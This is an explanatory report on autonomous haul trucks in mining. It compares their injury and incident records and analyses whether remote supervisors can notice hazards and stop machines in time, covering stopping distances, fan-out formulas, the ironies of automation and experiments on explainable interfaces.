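The fall in injuries is very large and unlikely to be due to chance. But many of the injuries in the crewed operation were to drivers' backs, necks and shoulders, caused by long hours in the seat, rough roads and heavy loading. Removing the driver prevents all of these, but doesn't show that a driverless truck can avoid hitting a fitter. The three injuries in the driverless operation were a shoulder injury from lifting a fuel hose, an injury during a braking test, and a hand injury from reaching into a spinning laser scanner.

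The comparison reverses when injuries are excluded, with driverless trucks having about 860 incidents per million hours and crewed trucks about 735. This does not prove that the driverless trucks drove worse, because the system records events that a driver might never report, such as drifting briefly out of a lane.

Wet or slippery roads were the most common hazard for the driverless trucks, with 116 incidents. Machines cleaning up around the excavators accounted for 66 incidents, obstacles on the road for 47 and lost communications for 38. Losing the network made the trucks stop immediately, which often sent them out of their lanes. For crewed trucks, the most common hazard was a driver who was unaware of the situation.

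The study's figures for the site's overall incident rate need caution because they appear inconsistent. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a 91 per cent fall, from 589 per million hours in the first year to 51 in the last, as evidence that automation reduces risk. But the highest rate in any single year was 858, while the rate for the whole period was 921. The rate for a whole period cannot be higher than every yearly rate if both use the same incidents and hours, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or have a different basis.

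### Why company safety claims are hard to compare

Companies usually report how much their fleets have moved. The latest figure for Roy Hill, in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026), is more than 500 million tonnes of material moved by 78 converted trucks, according to the equipment maker Epiroc and the mining company Hancock Iron Ore. *Roy Hill enters second decade of running Pilbara ore mine from Perth* (Shahid, 2026) gives the same number as the tonnes the operation has shipped since 2015, years before it had driverless trucks. *Full Self Hauling* (Borrás, 2026) reports 3 million tonnes for the fleet that uses Volvo's autonomous system.

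Tonnes measure output, not exposure to danger. If the invented quarry halved the length of its haul road, each hauler could carry more rock per hour and the injury rate per tonne would fall, even if every hour of work was as dangerous as before. Hours driven are a better measure, but they don't reflect how often people come near the haulers. For the quarry's fitters, the most useful figure would be injuries per thousand entries into the zone.

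Waymo found that its robotaxis had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to a November 2026 report in Fortune. Mines have no shared measure like this, and no large record of crewed driving on the same roads for comparison.

Reporting is also selective. Pascoe and colleagues, writing in the *World Safety Journal* (2022), counted six significant driverless truck incidents that had become public in Western Australia since 2014. The regulator published 53 summaries between 2010 and 2021, and one mine's database contained 432 incidents. When Pascoe and colleagues first searched that database for health and safety incidents, they missed many driverless ones because the mine had classed them as "financial". A slide that damages an empty truck may be a financial matter, but it could kill someone if a pick-up were passing.

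Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many collision near misses at its autonomous sites as at its crewed ones. This may be a real improvement, but the ratio depends on what each site counts as a near miss and who reports it. The light vehicle driver who passed less than 10 metres from a braking truck, for example, did not report it, and the event was found in replays. An executive of the Canadian oil company Suncor told a 2019 conference that safety performance at its first fully autonomous mine was "strong" and that most operators felt much safer, but Leonida's report of the talk gives no injury rate.

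The summary in Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) describes a fatal collision between a haul truck and a light vehicle at the Peak Downs mine on 24 July 2026. It does not mention whether the truck had a driver, so the death cannot yet be counted in the safety record of either autonomous or human-driven fleets.

Automation also changes people's jobs. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) describes mines redefining roles and retraining workers, and *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023) draws on interviews with 25 mine employees about the tasks that remain for people. Drivers no longer sit in the cabs, but technicians have to walk up to trucks that stop in awkward places. A fair comparison of injury rates would divide injuries to everyone involved in moving rock by the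 total hours they work.

### How far the record supports each view

There is considerable evidence that driverless trucks can avoid other vehicles. In 18 of the 53 Western Australian incidents, a crewed vehicle entered a driverless truck's permitted path and the truck braked. Eleven of these ended without a collision. Since the 2014 accident, suppliers have also added software that predicts where crewed vehicles are heading so that a truck can slow down earlier. The evidence is much weaker for people on foot, whom the trucks in the 2019 near miss did not detect at all.

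The evidence for separation is strongest where the separation is complete, as in the two 2019 truck collisions, which put nobody in danger. But those 18 incidents, the most common type in the summaries, happened where crewed vehicles and driverless trucks shared the roads. Electronic barriers also depend on people using them properly. At the mine Pascoe and colleagues studied, driverless trucks entered areas that should have been closed, because light vehicle drivers had forgotten to lock the areas or had not pressed the button properly.

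Whether supervisors prevent accidents is harder to judge, because a stop that comes in time may leave no accident to report. One of the regulator's summaries does describe a successful stop, in May 2018. An autonomous drill crossed into an area where people were working because somebody had entered its new boundary incorrectly. Workers in the pit noticed it and called in, and the control room operator stopped it about 15 metres from a crewed drill.

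## Whether a supervisor can notice a hazard and act in time

In the May 2018 incident, the control room had enough time to stop the drill rig after a radio call from the pit because a rig travels at about walking pace. A hauler at 40 km/h covers 11 metres a second. Whether it can be stopped in time depends on how long each step of the response takes and how many other machines need the supervisor's attention.

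### The steps between a hazard and a stop

A remote stop has seven steps. An alert or a camera picture reaches the screen, and the supervisor notices it, works out what is happening, decides what to do and gives the command. The command then crosses the network, and the machine brakes. Remote driving takes longer. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes an operator who receives a notification, assesses the situation, drives the vehicle back to a safe state and keeps monitoring it until the two disconnect.

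Video reaches a remote supervisor with a delay. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) measured the delays in a remotely driven car over commercial mobile networks in Luxembourg. An event in front of the camera appeared on the operator's screen about 0.2 seconds later. Automatic alerts are also delayed until the software recognises the hazard, which it may never do.

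Noticing the problem is the most variable part of a supervisor's response time. A supervisor already watching the right hauler notices almost immediately, but one who is busy with another may not notice for minutes.

Studies seldom separate understanding a hazard from deciding what to do about it. The nearest large body of evidence concerns drivers who take back control of a partly automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. These drivers were inside the only vehicle they had to think about, whereas a remote supervisor first has to work out which hauler is in trouble and where it is. Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, in *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, also stress that people who supervise autonomous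 ships need time to make sense of a situation before they act.

Anything more complicated than a stop takes much longer. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a system for supervising drone fleets, operators needed about 38 seconds to manually handle a collision warning or loss of satellite positioning, and about 51 seconds to replan a route.

In the Luxembourg tests, the command took about 0.3 seconds to get from the operator's steering wheel to the car's, which brought the total delay to about half a second. The network contributed about 0.025 seconds, while Provost and colleagues estimated that the camera and the car's steering mechanism together accounted for nearly 0.4 seconds, so a faster network would have helped very little. But the car was parked in the open, and the tests do not show what happens to the signal when a hauler drives behind a rock face. They also measured only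 steering, and a hauler's brakes may respond faster or slower.

A half-second delay matters little for a single stop command if the supervisor has already taken five seconds to send it. It matters more in teleoperation, where the driver bases every correction on an old picture. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people steered a simulated robot with a joystick while the control signal lagged by up to half a second. Their speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds of delay. The Luxembourg car's command delay was slightly beyond that range, so the quarry's supervisor has good reason to drive a bogged hauler very slowly.

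### Stopping distance with and without the supervisor

With a fixed rate of braking in place of friction and gradient, the earlier formula for stopping distance becomes:

Stopping distance (m) = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is in metres per second and a is the rate of braking. Suppose the quarry's hauler brakes at 2.5 m/s², between the dry-road and wet-ramp rates in the earlier examples. From 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the braking itself takes 4.4 seconds and 25 metres.

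If the hauler detects a person and applies its brakes within 0.5 seconds, it travels 5.6 metres before braking and stops after about 30 metres in total. If a supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice, understand and press stop, and the link adds 0.5 seconds, the hauler travels 61 metres before braking and stops after about 86 metres in total. The last column of the table gives the supervisor 20 seconds, close to the longest mean in the review of takeover times.

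| Speed | Automatic detection (0.5 s) | Supervisor (5 s + 0.5 s link) | Supervisor (20 s + 0.5 s link) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 30 m | 86 m | 252 m |
| 25 km/h | 13 m | 48 m | 152 m |
| 15 km/h | 6 m | 26 m | 89 m |

In the earlier example, where a fitter steps out 50 metres ahead of a hauler, automatic braking at this rate stops the hauler 20 metres short of the fitter. A hauler that relies on the supervisor reaches the fitter at full speed, and even a perfect radio link would shorten its stopping distance by less than 6 metres.

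Automatic braking covers people, vehicles and rocks that the sensors detect at least 30 metres away, whether or not a supervisor is watching. It does not cover a person whom the software mistakes for dust, a person standing just around a bend, or a road edge that is giving way.

A supervisor can deal with hazards that develop over a minute or more, as long as the screen or the radio reveals them. Examples are approaching rain, a pick-up on the wrong road half a kilometre away, and a work area drawn incorrectly on the map. Once a hauler has started to slide down a wet ramp, neither the supervisor nor the scanner can do much, because the tyres no longer have enough grip for the brakes to work.

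### How many machines one person can supervise

The five seconds in this calculation assume that the supervisor is free to respond. With several machines, that depends on how often each one needs help and for how long. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore the machine before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to put it right. The number of machines that one person can handle is called the fan-out:

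Fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose each of the quarry's haulers runs for 10 minutes before it needs 2 minutes of help. While one hauler runs alone, the supervisor can help five others for 2 minutes each and return when the first needs help again. The fan-out is 10 / 2 + 1 = 6.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The quarry's four haulers would take up 67 per cent of the supervisor's time, and a fifth would raise this to 83 per cent. Six would take up all of it, and the supervisor could keep up only if each request arrived just as the previous one was finished.

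Cummings and Mitchell also pointed out that the simple formula leaves out waiting. A machine may wait because the supervisor is helping another one, or because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help. Waiting time (WT) takes up part of each cycle in the same way as interaction time, so they added it to the formula:

Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each hauler waits 3 minutes on average, the fan-out falls to 10 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 3 haulers, one fewer than the quarry has.

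In a test of the idea, 12 people, nine of whom had flying experience, each supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions. One session had 7 events that required a change of plan and the other had 13. Allowing for the time drones spent waiting for the supervisor reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much help the software gave. Problems that the participants had not noticed caused 63 per cent of the waiting time in the session with 7 events and 72 per cent in the session with 13.

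More help from the software was not always better. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones that needed them. In the most automated version, the drones acted by themselves unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds, yet waiting still cut the predicted fan-out by 36 per cent. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected formula as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

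Other studies give somewhat higher numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in *Fan-out*, an early experiment by Olsen and Wood, the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. In *FleetScape*, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of the interactions were launches of recharged drones, which took about 5 seconds each. Together with the times for the longer interactions, these figures imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones, without allowing for waiting time.

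Fan-out is a better guide to production than to safety. The formula counts a hauler as needing help only when its performance drops, for instance because it has stopped at a fallen rock. It therefore leaves out a hauler driving normally towards slumping ground.

### Ratios in real fleets

Published staffing ratios are scarce, and the best known concern robotaxis. Future Transport News reports Khastgir's figures of about 1.5 remote operators per vehicle at Cruise, when it was still running, and a "believed" one per vehicle at Waymo. These ratios are far more cautious than a fan-out of six, but they are hard to interpret because a company that employs one operator per car may have only a quarter of them on duty at a time, and some may spend their shifts talking to passengers. The Waymo figure is also hearsay, and a true one-to-one ratio on every shift would remove much of the reason for taking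 the driver out.

At Wilpinjong, a trainee supervising three dozers, with an instructor alongside, did not notice the one that hit the excavator. This is a single case, but the simple formula would allow one person to supervise well over three machines that need help only occasionally.

Most road studies with larger numbers of vehicles have been simulations. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, describe an earlier project in which 15 participants monitored 10 automated trucks and had to assist in five events. Participants mainly complained that they lacked information, such as a view all round the truck, and could not tell when the truck was ready to drive itself again.

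### Experiments with several vehicles

Colley and colleagues tested what happens when several vehicles ask for help at once. They recruited 23 people aged 18 to 28 with no experience of remote control. Between one and four simulated cars approached roadworks that they could not pass without help, and participants had two minutes to guide them all through. Participants guided the cars by placing waypoints, drawing a path with the mouse, or choosing from paths that the car suggested.

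As the number of cars rose, the participants missed more requests and left each car waiting longer. They rated their workload at 5.5 on a 20-point scale with one car and 9.5 with four. They missed the most requests when drawing paths by hand, especially with four cars. When they chose a suggested path instead, the cars waited the least and the workload was lowest. A quarry could apply this by letting the supervisor choose between two suggested detours for a blocked hauler instead of drawing one.

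Some conditions of the experiment made the participants' task easier. The cars avoided collisions by themselves, the simulated link had no delay, and everybody knew that requests were about to arrive. The experiment therefore measured how well people handle a burst of work, but not whether they notice a problem after three quiet hours.

A study at the drone delivery company Wing reached a much more optimistic conclusion. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) observed six Wing pilots supervising simulated deliveries in hour-long sessions, first with about 30 drones in the air and later with an average of 76. The pilots also had to deal with nearby crewed aircraft and a change in the weather. A computer model had predicted that they would be overloaded in both sessions, but their workload, as estimated from wearable sensors, generally stayed in the normal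 range and did not differ significantly between conditions. Adams and colleagues concluded that the results debunk the theory that adding drones harms a pilot's performance.

Six people are too few to support that conclusion, because a study this small can easily miss a real difference. Every pilot also had the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice. The result is still important because the pilots were trained staff using their normal interface. It probably reflects how little each drone needed from them. The drones flew and avoided hazards reliably, and the pilots spent most of their time watching the airspace, which is a single task regardless of the number of drones.

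The weather test went less well. The pilots knew roughly when an updated report was due and that they should pause operations in bad weather, but they often took some time to notice the new report. A few had still not paused operations more than two minutes later. At the quarry, an unread weather report could leave the whole fleet driving at dry-road speed on a wet ramp.

Together, the experiments suggest that how hard machines are to supervise depends less on how many there are than on how many events need a person and whether those events happen at the same time. For example, 76 reliable drones can be easier to supervise than four cars stuck at roadworks.

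### The ironies of automation

Better machines reduce the number of events but create a different problem. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about process plants and aircraft, describes how designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks nobody knows how to automate. These include watching the automation in case it fails.

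Bainbridge noted that, according to vigilance research, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Most people therefore cannot do the job if a quarry relies on them to spot a rare hazard over a ten-hour shift. Similarly, Khastgir and Kim's tutorial on remote operation described operators watching several video feeds as particularly prone to reduced alertness, and added that both too little and too much work cause lapses.

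A second difficulty is that supervisors of reliable machines lose their skills because they seldom use them. When something does go wrong, it is likely to be unusual, so they must handle a hard problem with little recent practice. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training.

Remote driving may take considerable practice. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed real trips in Las Vegas, with a safety driver on board. Safety-related events, such as braking late for a traffic sign, were most frequent among remote drivers with less than 200 km of experience. If the quarry's supervisor drives a bogged hauler 300 metres once a week, reaching 200 km will take nearly 13 years. The supervisor may need less practice than that, because city streets are harder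 than a quarry in many ways, but ordinary work will not provide enough.

The third difficulty is that a supervisor who has not been following events has no mental picture of them. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who turns to a hauler only when it raises an alert has to build a picture of the situation in seconds.

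The quarry's supervisor can stop a hauler more easily than Bainbridge's operators could make their systems safe. A chemical plant or an aircraft needs continued control, while a hauler usually becomes safe when it stops, and pressing a button takes little skill. Deciding whether a fleet is safe to restart, however, takes a good understanding of the system. The near miss of December 2019 and the collision at Goonyella both happened when trucks moved off again after a communications failure.

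### Alerts that arrive together

A communications failure also shows why average workload can mislead. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, estimated that one person would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time with ten robots that occasionally needed rescuing, depending on the task. These figures come from tests of a single robot, and the study warns that they place no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

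If the ten robots got into trouble independently, two or more would need help at the same moment only about 4 per cent of the time, even at the highest of these rates. But machines on one site often stop for the same reason. When a radio mast fails at the quarry, all four haulers stop at once. If each restart takes the supervisor 2 minutes, the last hauler waits 6 minutes, and production managers will be phoning the supervisor for most of that time. Under that pressure, the supervisor may well skip a camera check.

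### Giving the supervisor more time

Those who want the supervisor to be one of the safeguards accept most of this evidence. They propose changing the task so that a person responding at ordinary speed can notice a hazard and act in time.

Driving more slowly is the most direct way to give a supervisor time to act. At 15 km/h, a hauler whose supervisor takes five seconds to react stops in 26 metres, slightly less than a hauler at 40 km/h with automatic detection. Colley and colleagues cite Cummings and others, who consider remote takeover within seconds unsafe at high speed and would limit it to vehicles that are moving at less than 10 miles an hour (16 km/h) or have already pulled over. At that speed every trip takes more than twice as long as at 40 km/h, so a quarry would probably slow its haulers only near the workshop, after rain, or wherever the sensors work poorly.

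Another approach is for the machine to stop before requesting help. If a tired supervisor responds slowly, the delay then affects production rather than anyone's immediate safety. This works only if the machine detects that it has a problem. Stopping can also create new hazards. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviewed incidents with driverless road vehicles and found that many required emergency crews at the scene to contact remote assistance or switch off the self-driving system by hand. A hauler that stops on a single-lane ramp could block an ambulance, so the quarry needs places where haulers can stop safely and people nearby who know how to move them.

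Queues can handle some simultaneous requests. *Reverse to Advance* proposes that alerts wait in line and that only the robot concerned pause while the others continue, though it did not test this with several robots. For a fleet, the order of alerts also matters. One participant in Colley and colleagues' experiment wanted the main view to switch automatically to the most urgent case. That would help if the software ranked urgency correctly, but a hazard it failed to recognise would be at the bottom of the list or missing from it.

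Rotating supervisors helps them stay vigilant. If nobody can watch effectively for more than half an hour, the quarry needs a second trained person to swap with, and its ratio falls from four haulers per person to two. Less labor is lost if the person off watch does other useful work, such as planning the next day's road closures. Supervisors also need to practice their skills, mostly in a simulator, because a well-run fleet has too few real emergencies.

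These measures help with hazards that build up over a minute or so. But Bainbridge argued that a failure that develops within seconds and without warning requires a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If no such response is possible and the consequences are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the system.

### What a site would have to measure

None of these studies took place in a mine control room, so the quarry cannot tell from them how quickly its supervisor will react. It could find out by staging hazards without warning during ordinary shifts, for example by showing a recorded picture of a cracked ramp on the screen or having a pick-up enter a closed road far from any hauler. It would measure the time from the start of the hazard until the hauler receives the stop command. Some tests should take place late in a night shift, and some while the supervisor is helping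 another machine.

The slowest responses matter more than the average. Suppose a hazard allows 10 seconds, and a supervisor takes 3 seconds to respond in nine tests and 40 in the tenth. One response in ten is far too late, even though the mean is under 7 seconds. A hazard that the supervisor never notices has no response time, so it must be counted as a failure instead of being left out of the average.

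The quarry would need 29 successes in 29 tests to show with 95 per cent confidence that its supervisors catch at least nine hazards in ten, the success rate that engineers customarily assume for a response to an alarm. If the supervisors missed one hazard, it would need 46 tests in total. At one test a week, 29 tests would take more than six months. More frequent tests would take less time but would keep the supervisors unusually alert, so they would do better in the tests than in normal work.

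The quarry should do this separately for each kind of hazard, since supervisors who respond well to cracked ramps may still respond poorly to stray pick-ups. It should also log how long each hauler runs without help, how long each intervention takes and how long haulers wait, to replace the invented 10, 2 and 3 minutes with measurements. Hoem and colleagues describe a similar approach for autonomous ships, where designers define the situations a ship must handle and assign each one to the automation or to a person. If the measured response is too slow for a hazard, the quarry has to assign that hazard to the machine or to a barrier, or slow the haulers enough for the supervisor to act in time.

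## Whether explanations on the control interface help the supervisor

When one of the quarry's haulers stops on the ramp, the supervisor has to work out why before deciding whether to restart it. Designers hope to speed up this diagnosis with an explainable control interface, a display that shows what a machine is doing and why, and what it will do next, along with its confidence level. The Machinery Regulation already requires a complete and accurate view of the machine, and explanations add reasons and forecasts.

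### What an explanation can contain

Suppose hauler 3 is carrying rock to the crusher when it stops for an object that its software cannot identify. The display could give the supervisor five kinds of information:

- **Current state and goal.** Hauler 3 is stationary on the ramp with a load for the crusher.
- **Reason for the action.** The radar has detected an object 28 metres ahead, and the camera software cannot classify it.
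- **Predicted next action.** The hauler will wait for an answer, then pass the object on the left at 5 km/h if the supervisor approves.
- **Uncertainty.** The object is probably a rock, but the software cannot rule out a crouching person.
- **What would change the decision.** The hauler would drive on by itself if the object left its lane.

If the controller follows a fixed rule that stops the hauler whenever the radar measures less than 30 metres to an object, the display can show the rule and the measurement, and the supervisor learns exactly why the hauler stopped. A neural network has no such rule to display, so designers usually add a separate program that estimates afterwards which inputs influenced the result. This estimate can be plausible but wrong. The display might attribute the stop to the object's height when the network had reacted to a shadow, and the supervisor would then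 check the wrong thing.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, describe a way to test such accounts. They rank the inputs by their supposed importance, replace the top ones with values from the training data, and measure how far the software's probability for its original answer falls:

Drop = original probability − average probability after the replacement

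They do this for the top one, two, three, four and five inputs and average the drops. Suppose the hauler's software gives "rock" a probability of 80 per cent, and the explanation attributes this to the radar echo. If the probability is still 78 per cent when other echoes replace that one, the echo hardly mattered and the explanation is misleading. A large drop supports the explanation, although other inputs may have mattered too.

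### The three levels of transparency

Many designers organise this information with a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It borrows the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and predicting) and applies them to what an operator needs to know about a machine. For hauler 3, one screen could cover all three levels:

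| Level | Information | On the screen for hauler 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State, goal and proposed action | Stopped on ramp, loaded, bound for crusher. Proposes to pass object on the left. |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | Radar: object 0.6 m high, 28 m ahead. Camera: no match. Lane is wide enough to pass. |
| 3 | Expected outcome and its uncertainty | Passing takes 20 seconds. If it waits, hauler 1 arrives behind it in 4 minutes. Probably a rock; person not ruled out. |

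A supervisor does not always need every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough when time is short. If another hauler were approaching, for example, the supervisor could skip the radar details.

The model is meant to help operators accept good advice and reject bad advice. Chen and colleagues stress that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. A supervisor who learns that the camera software performs badly in dust should trust it less on a dusty day. Trust alone is therefore a poor measure of success, because a display could raise trust in wrong suggestions as well as right ones.

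### Experiments with advice that is sometimes wrong

The most useful experiments give people an aid that makes mistakes and count how often they notice the mistakes. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions, choosing which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time.

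For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also had graphs of the aid's calculations. These graphs reflected what the aid had actually calculated, so its mistakes were visible. If it had overlooked rain on a route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. The average results were:

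| Measure | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The detailed display made people faster and more willing to accept good advice, but no better at rejecting bad advice. At the quarry, that display would help production much more than safety. If the software suggests 1,000 restarts a year and 20 are dangerous, a supervisor who performed like these students would approve 5.6 of the dangerous ones with the basic display and 5.4 with the detailed one.

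*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with this type of task and found the same pattern. More detail improved speed, workload and trust, and helped people accept correct advice, but it did not help them reject wrong advice. It also made people more inclined to agree with the aid in general. In a related experiment, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues) found that extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although people seemed to examine the information more closely without one.

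These results come from students, who had one task at a time. Results from people who do the job are more encouraging. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The related dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their workload. However, interpreting a system's plan correctly is easier than noticing that the plan is wrong. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that explanations helped factory workers sort pictures of electronic products into faultless and defective ones, in a task designed with Siemens. Those workers could see the product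 for themselves, as a supervisor with a clear camera picture can.

Experiments with robots suggest that a little information may be enough. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people shared control of an assistive robot that tried to infer their goal. People made fewer corrections when the interface displayed the inferred goal. Displaying the probability of every possible goal did not consistently help. For hauler 3, the message "proposes to pass on the left" may therefore help the supervisor more than a chart of eleven possible objects.

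Explanations can also help when a machine refuses an order. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them right away. Their trust fell about as much whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time with an explanation. A hauler that refuses to restart because its scanner still detects somebody could display that reason to the supervisor. Otherwise, the supervisor may mistake the refusal for a fault and send a fitter to override it.

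### Explanations from language models

A language model can answer a supervisor's questions in ordinary sentences, which seems well suited to someone with four haulers and little time. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 57 people who knew something about AI. Each person judged 20 alerts, 14 correct and 6 wrong, from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones.

One group saw only the system's verdict, another had a dashboard of explanations, and the third could question a language model that drew on the same evidence as the dashboard. Participants answered once before using the interface and once after.

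| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but anyone who accepted all 20 verdicts would have scored 70 per cent, and the language model's users did barely better than that. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they nearly always gave up their own answer. They still rated the language model slightly more useful than the dashboard. The gap between the dashboard and the language model is uncertain, because each group had about 19 people and the two were not separately tested against each other. The drop from 57 per cent is large enough to worry about with either.

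In a larger study, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 134 industrial decision-makers used either a dashboard or a language-model chat for three increasingly difficult tasks with factory data. Chat users reported less mental workload, but this advantage shrank as the tasks became harder. Average accuracy was 76 per cent with chat and 73 per cent with the dashboard, a difference that could be due to chance. On the hardest task, the chat group scored 47 per cent and the dashboard group 50 per cent.

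Figliè and colleagues recommend combining chat with a graphical overview and evidence that users can check. At the quarry, the supervisor could use chat to ask how often haulers have stopped at the same bend this week. When deciding on a restart, the supervisor should look at the camera picture and the radar reading, because a fluent summary can leave out an important detail.

### How explanations can mislead

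A critic can argue from these results that explanations mostly persuade. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who disagreed with an AI switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a care robot contradicted a person's memory, and many participants were still likely to follow it when they suspected a malfunction. This excessive trust appeared whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency.

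Supervisors may trust their machines even more than these participants trusted their aids. The aids in the drone experiments were wrong in 20 to 25 per cent of missions, so people had good reason to stay suspicious. A supervisor whose hauler makes a wrong suggestion once in 50 times will see long runs of correct ones. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites an earlier experiment in which a detailed display did not stop people from accepting wrong advice from an aid they knew to be highly reliable.

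Explanations also take time to read. Chen and colleagues expected more information to increase workload. The drone experiments found the opposite, but their participants had up to 30 seconds for each decision and no other tasks. At four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes 10 seconds to read, and a hauler at 40 km/h travels 111 metres in that time. An explanation therefore helps a supervisor decide whether to restart a stationary hauler, but is nearly useless for deciding whether to stop a moving one.

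Perhaps the most serious objection is that an explanation can make a screen that relies on the hauler's own perception seem more reliable than it is. If the software misses a fitter, the screen can still look complete because it accounts for every object on the software's list. In the drone experiment, participants could find an overlooked factor by comparing the graph with the map. The supervisor can make a similar comparison only if the display shows something independent of the software's list, such as the raw camera picture.

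### Making wrong advice easier to reject

Defenders of explainable interfaces reply that designers can do more than add detail. They can also show uncertainty, though how they show it matters. In the 2024 drone experiment, some participants also learned whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, but this had no overall benefit. These participants rejected 74 per cent of the wrong advice when the aid was somewhat confident and 64 per cent when it was highly confident, but they were also more likely to reject correct advice at the lower confidence level.

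The label was of limited use because even the "somewhat confident" advice was right 60 per cent of the time. An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, which the 2024 paper discusses, had better results with pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. Their aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and 25 per cent when it was low, so its confidence separated good advice from bad. Before putting a confidence label on the screen, the quarry should therefore check past cases to see whether the software is wrong more often when its confidence is low. The label will make matters worse if the software reports high confidence when it mistakes people for dust.

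The display can instead mark the weak evidence. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's performance dropped less under heavy demands when colours showed how reliable each source of information was. They also recommend ranges and graphics over numerical probabilities, which people often misread. For hauler 3, the display could turn the camera reading yellow in dust, show the age of every picture, and shade any stretch of road that no sensor covers, so that the supervisor at least knows where a person could be standing undetected.

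Another proposal is to match the detail to the urgency. Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people could do this themselves, in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. Participants asked for the detailed display on 41 per cent of missions on average, and about a fifth never asked for it. They chose it more often for missions they considered difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice did not improve their decisions. It would probably be safer for designers to set the detail in advance, showing a short message and a stop button while a hauler is moving, and the full evidence before a restart.

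The interface can also show reasons against the software's suggestion. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a language model that gave supporting reasons when a user's trust was low and counterarguments when it was high. At these extremes of trust, users answered 67.8 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 58.4 per cent without the adjustment. The questions came from a standard AI test rather than a control room, and the method requires knowing how much the user trusts the system. A quarry could avoid needing this information by always displaying the best reason not to restart, such as "person not ruled out".

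Nguyen and colleagues suggest features that make people stop and think before they decide. Before displaying the software's classification, the quarry's interface could prompt the supervisor to look at the camera picture and record what the object is. That adds a few seconds to each restart. It also gives the quarry a record of how often the supervisor and the software disagree, and which was right.

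### Designing the screen and its alarms

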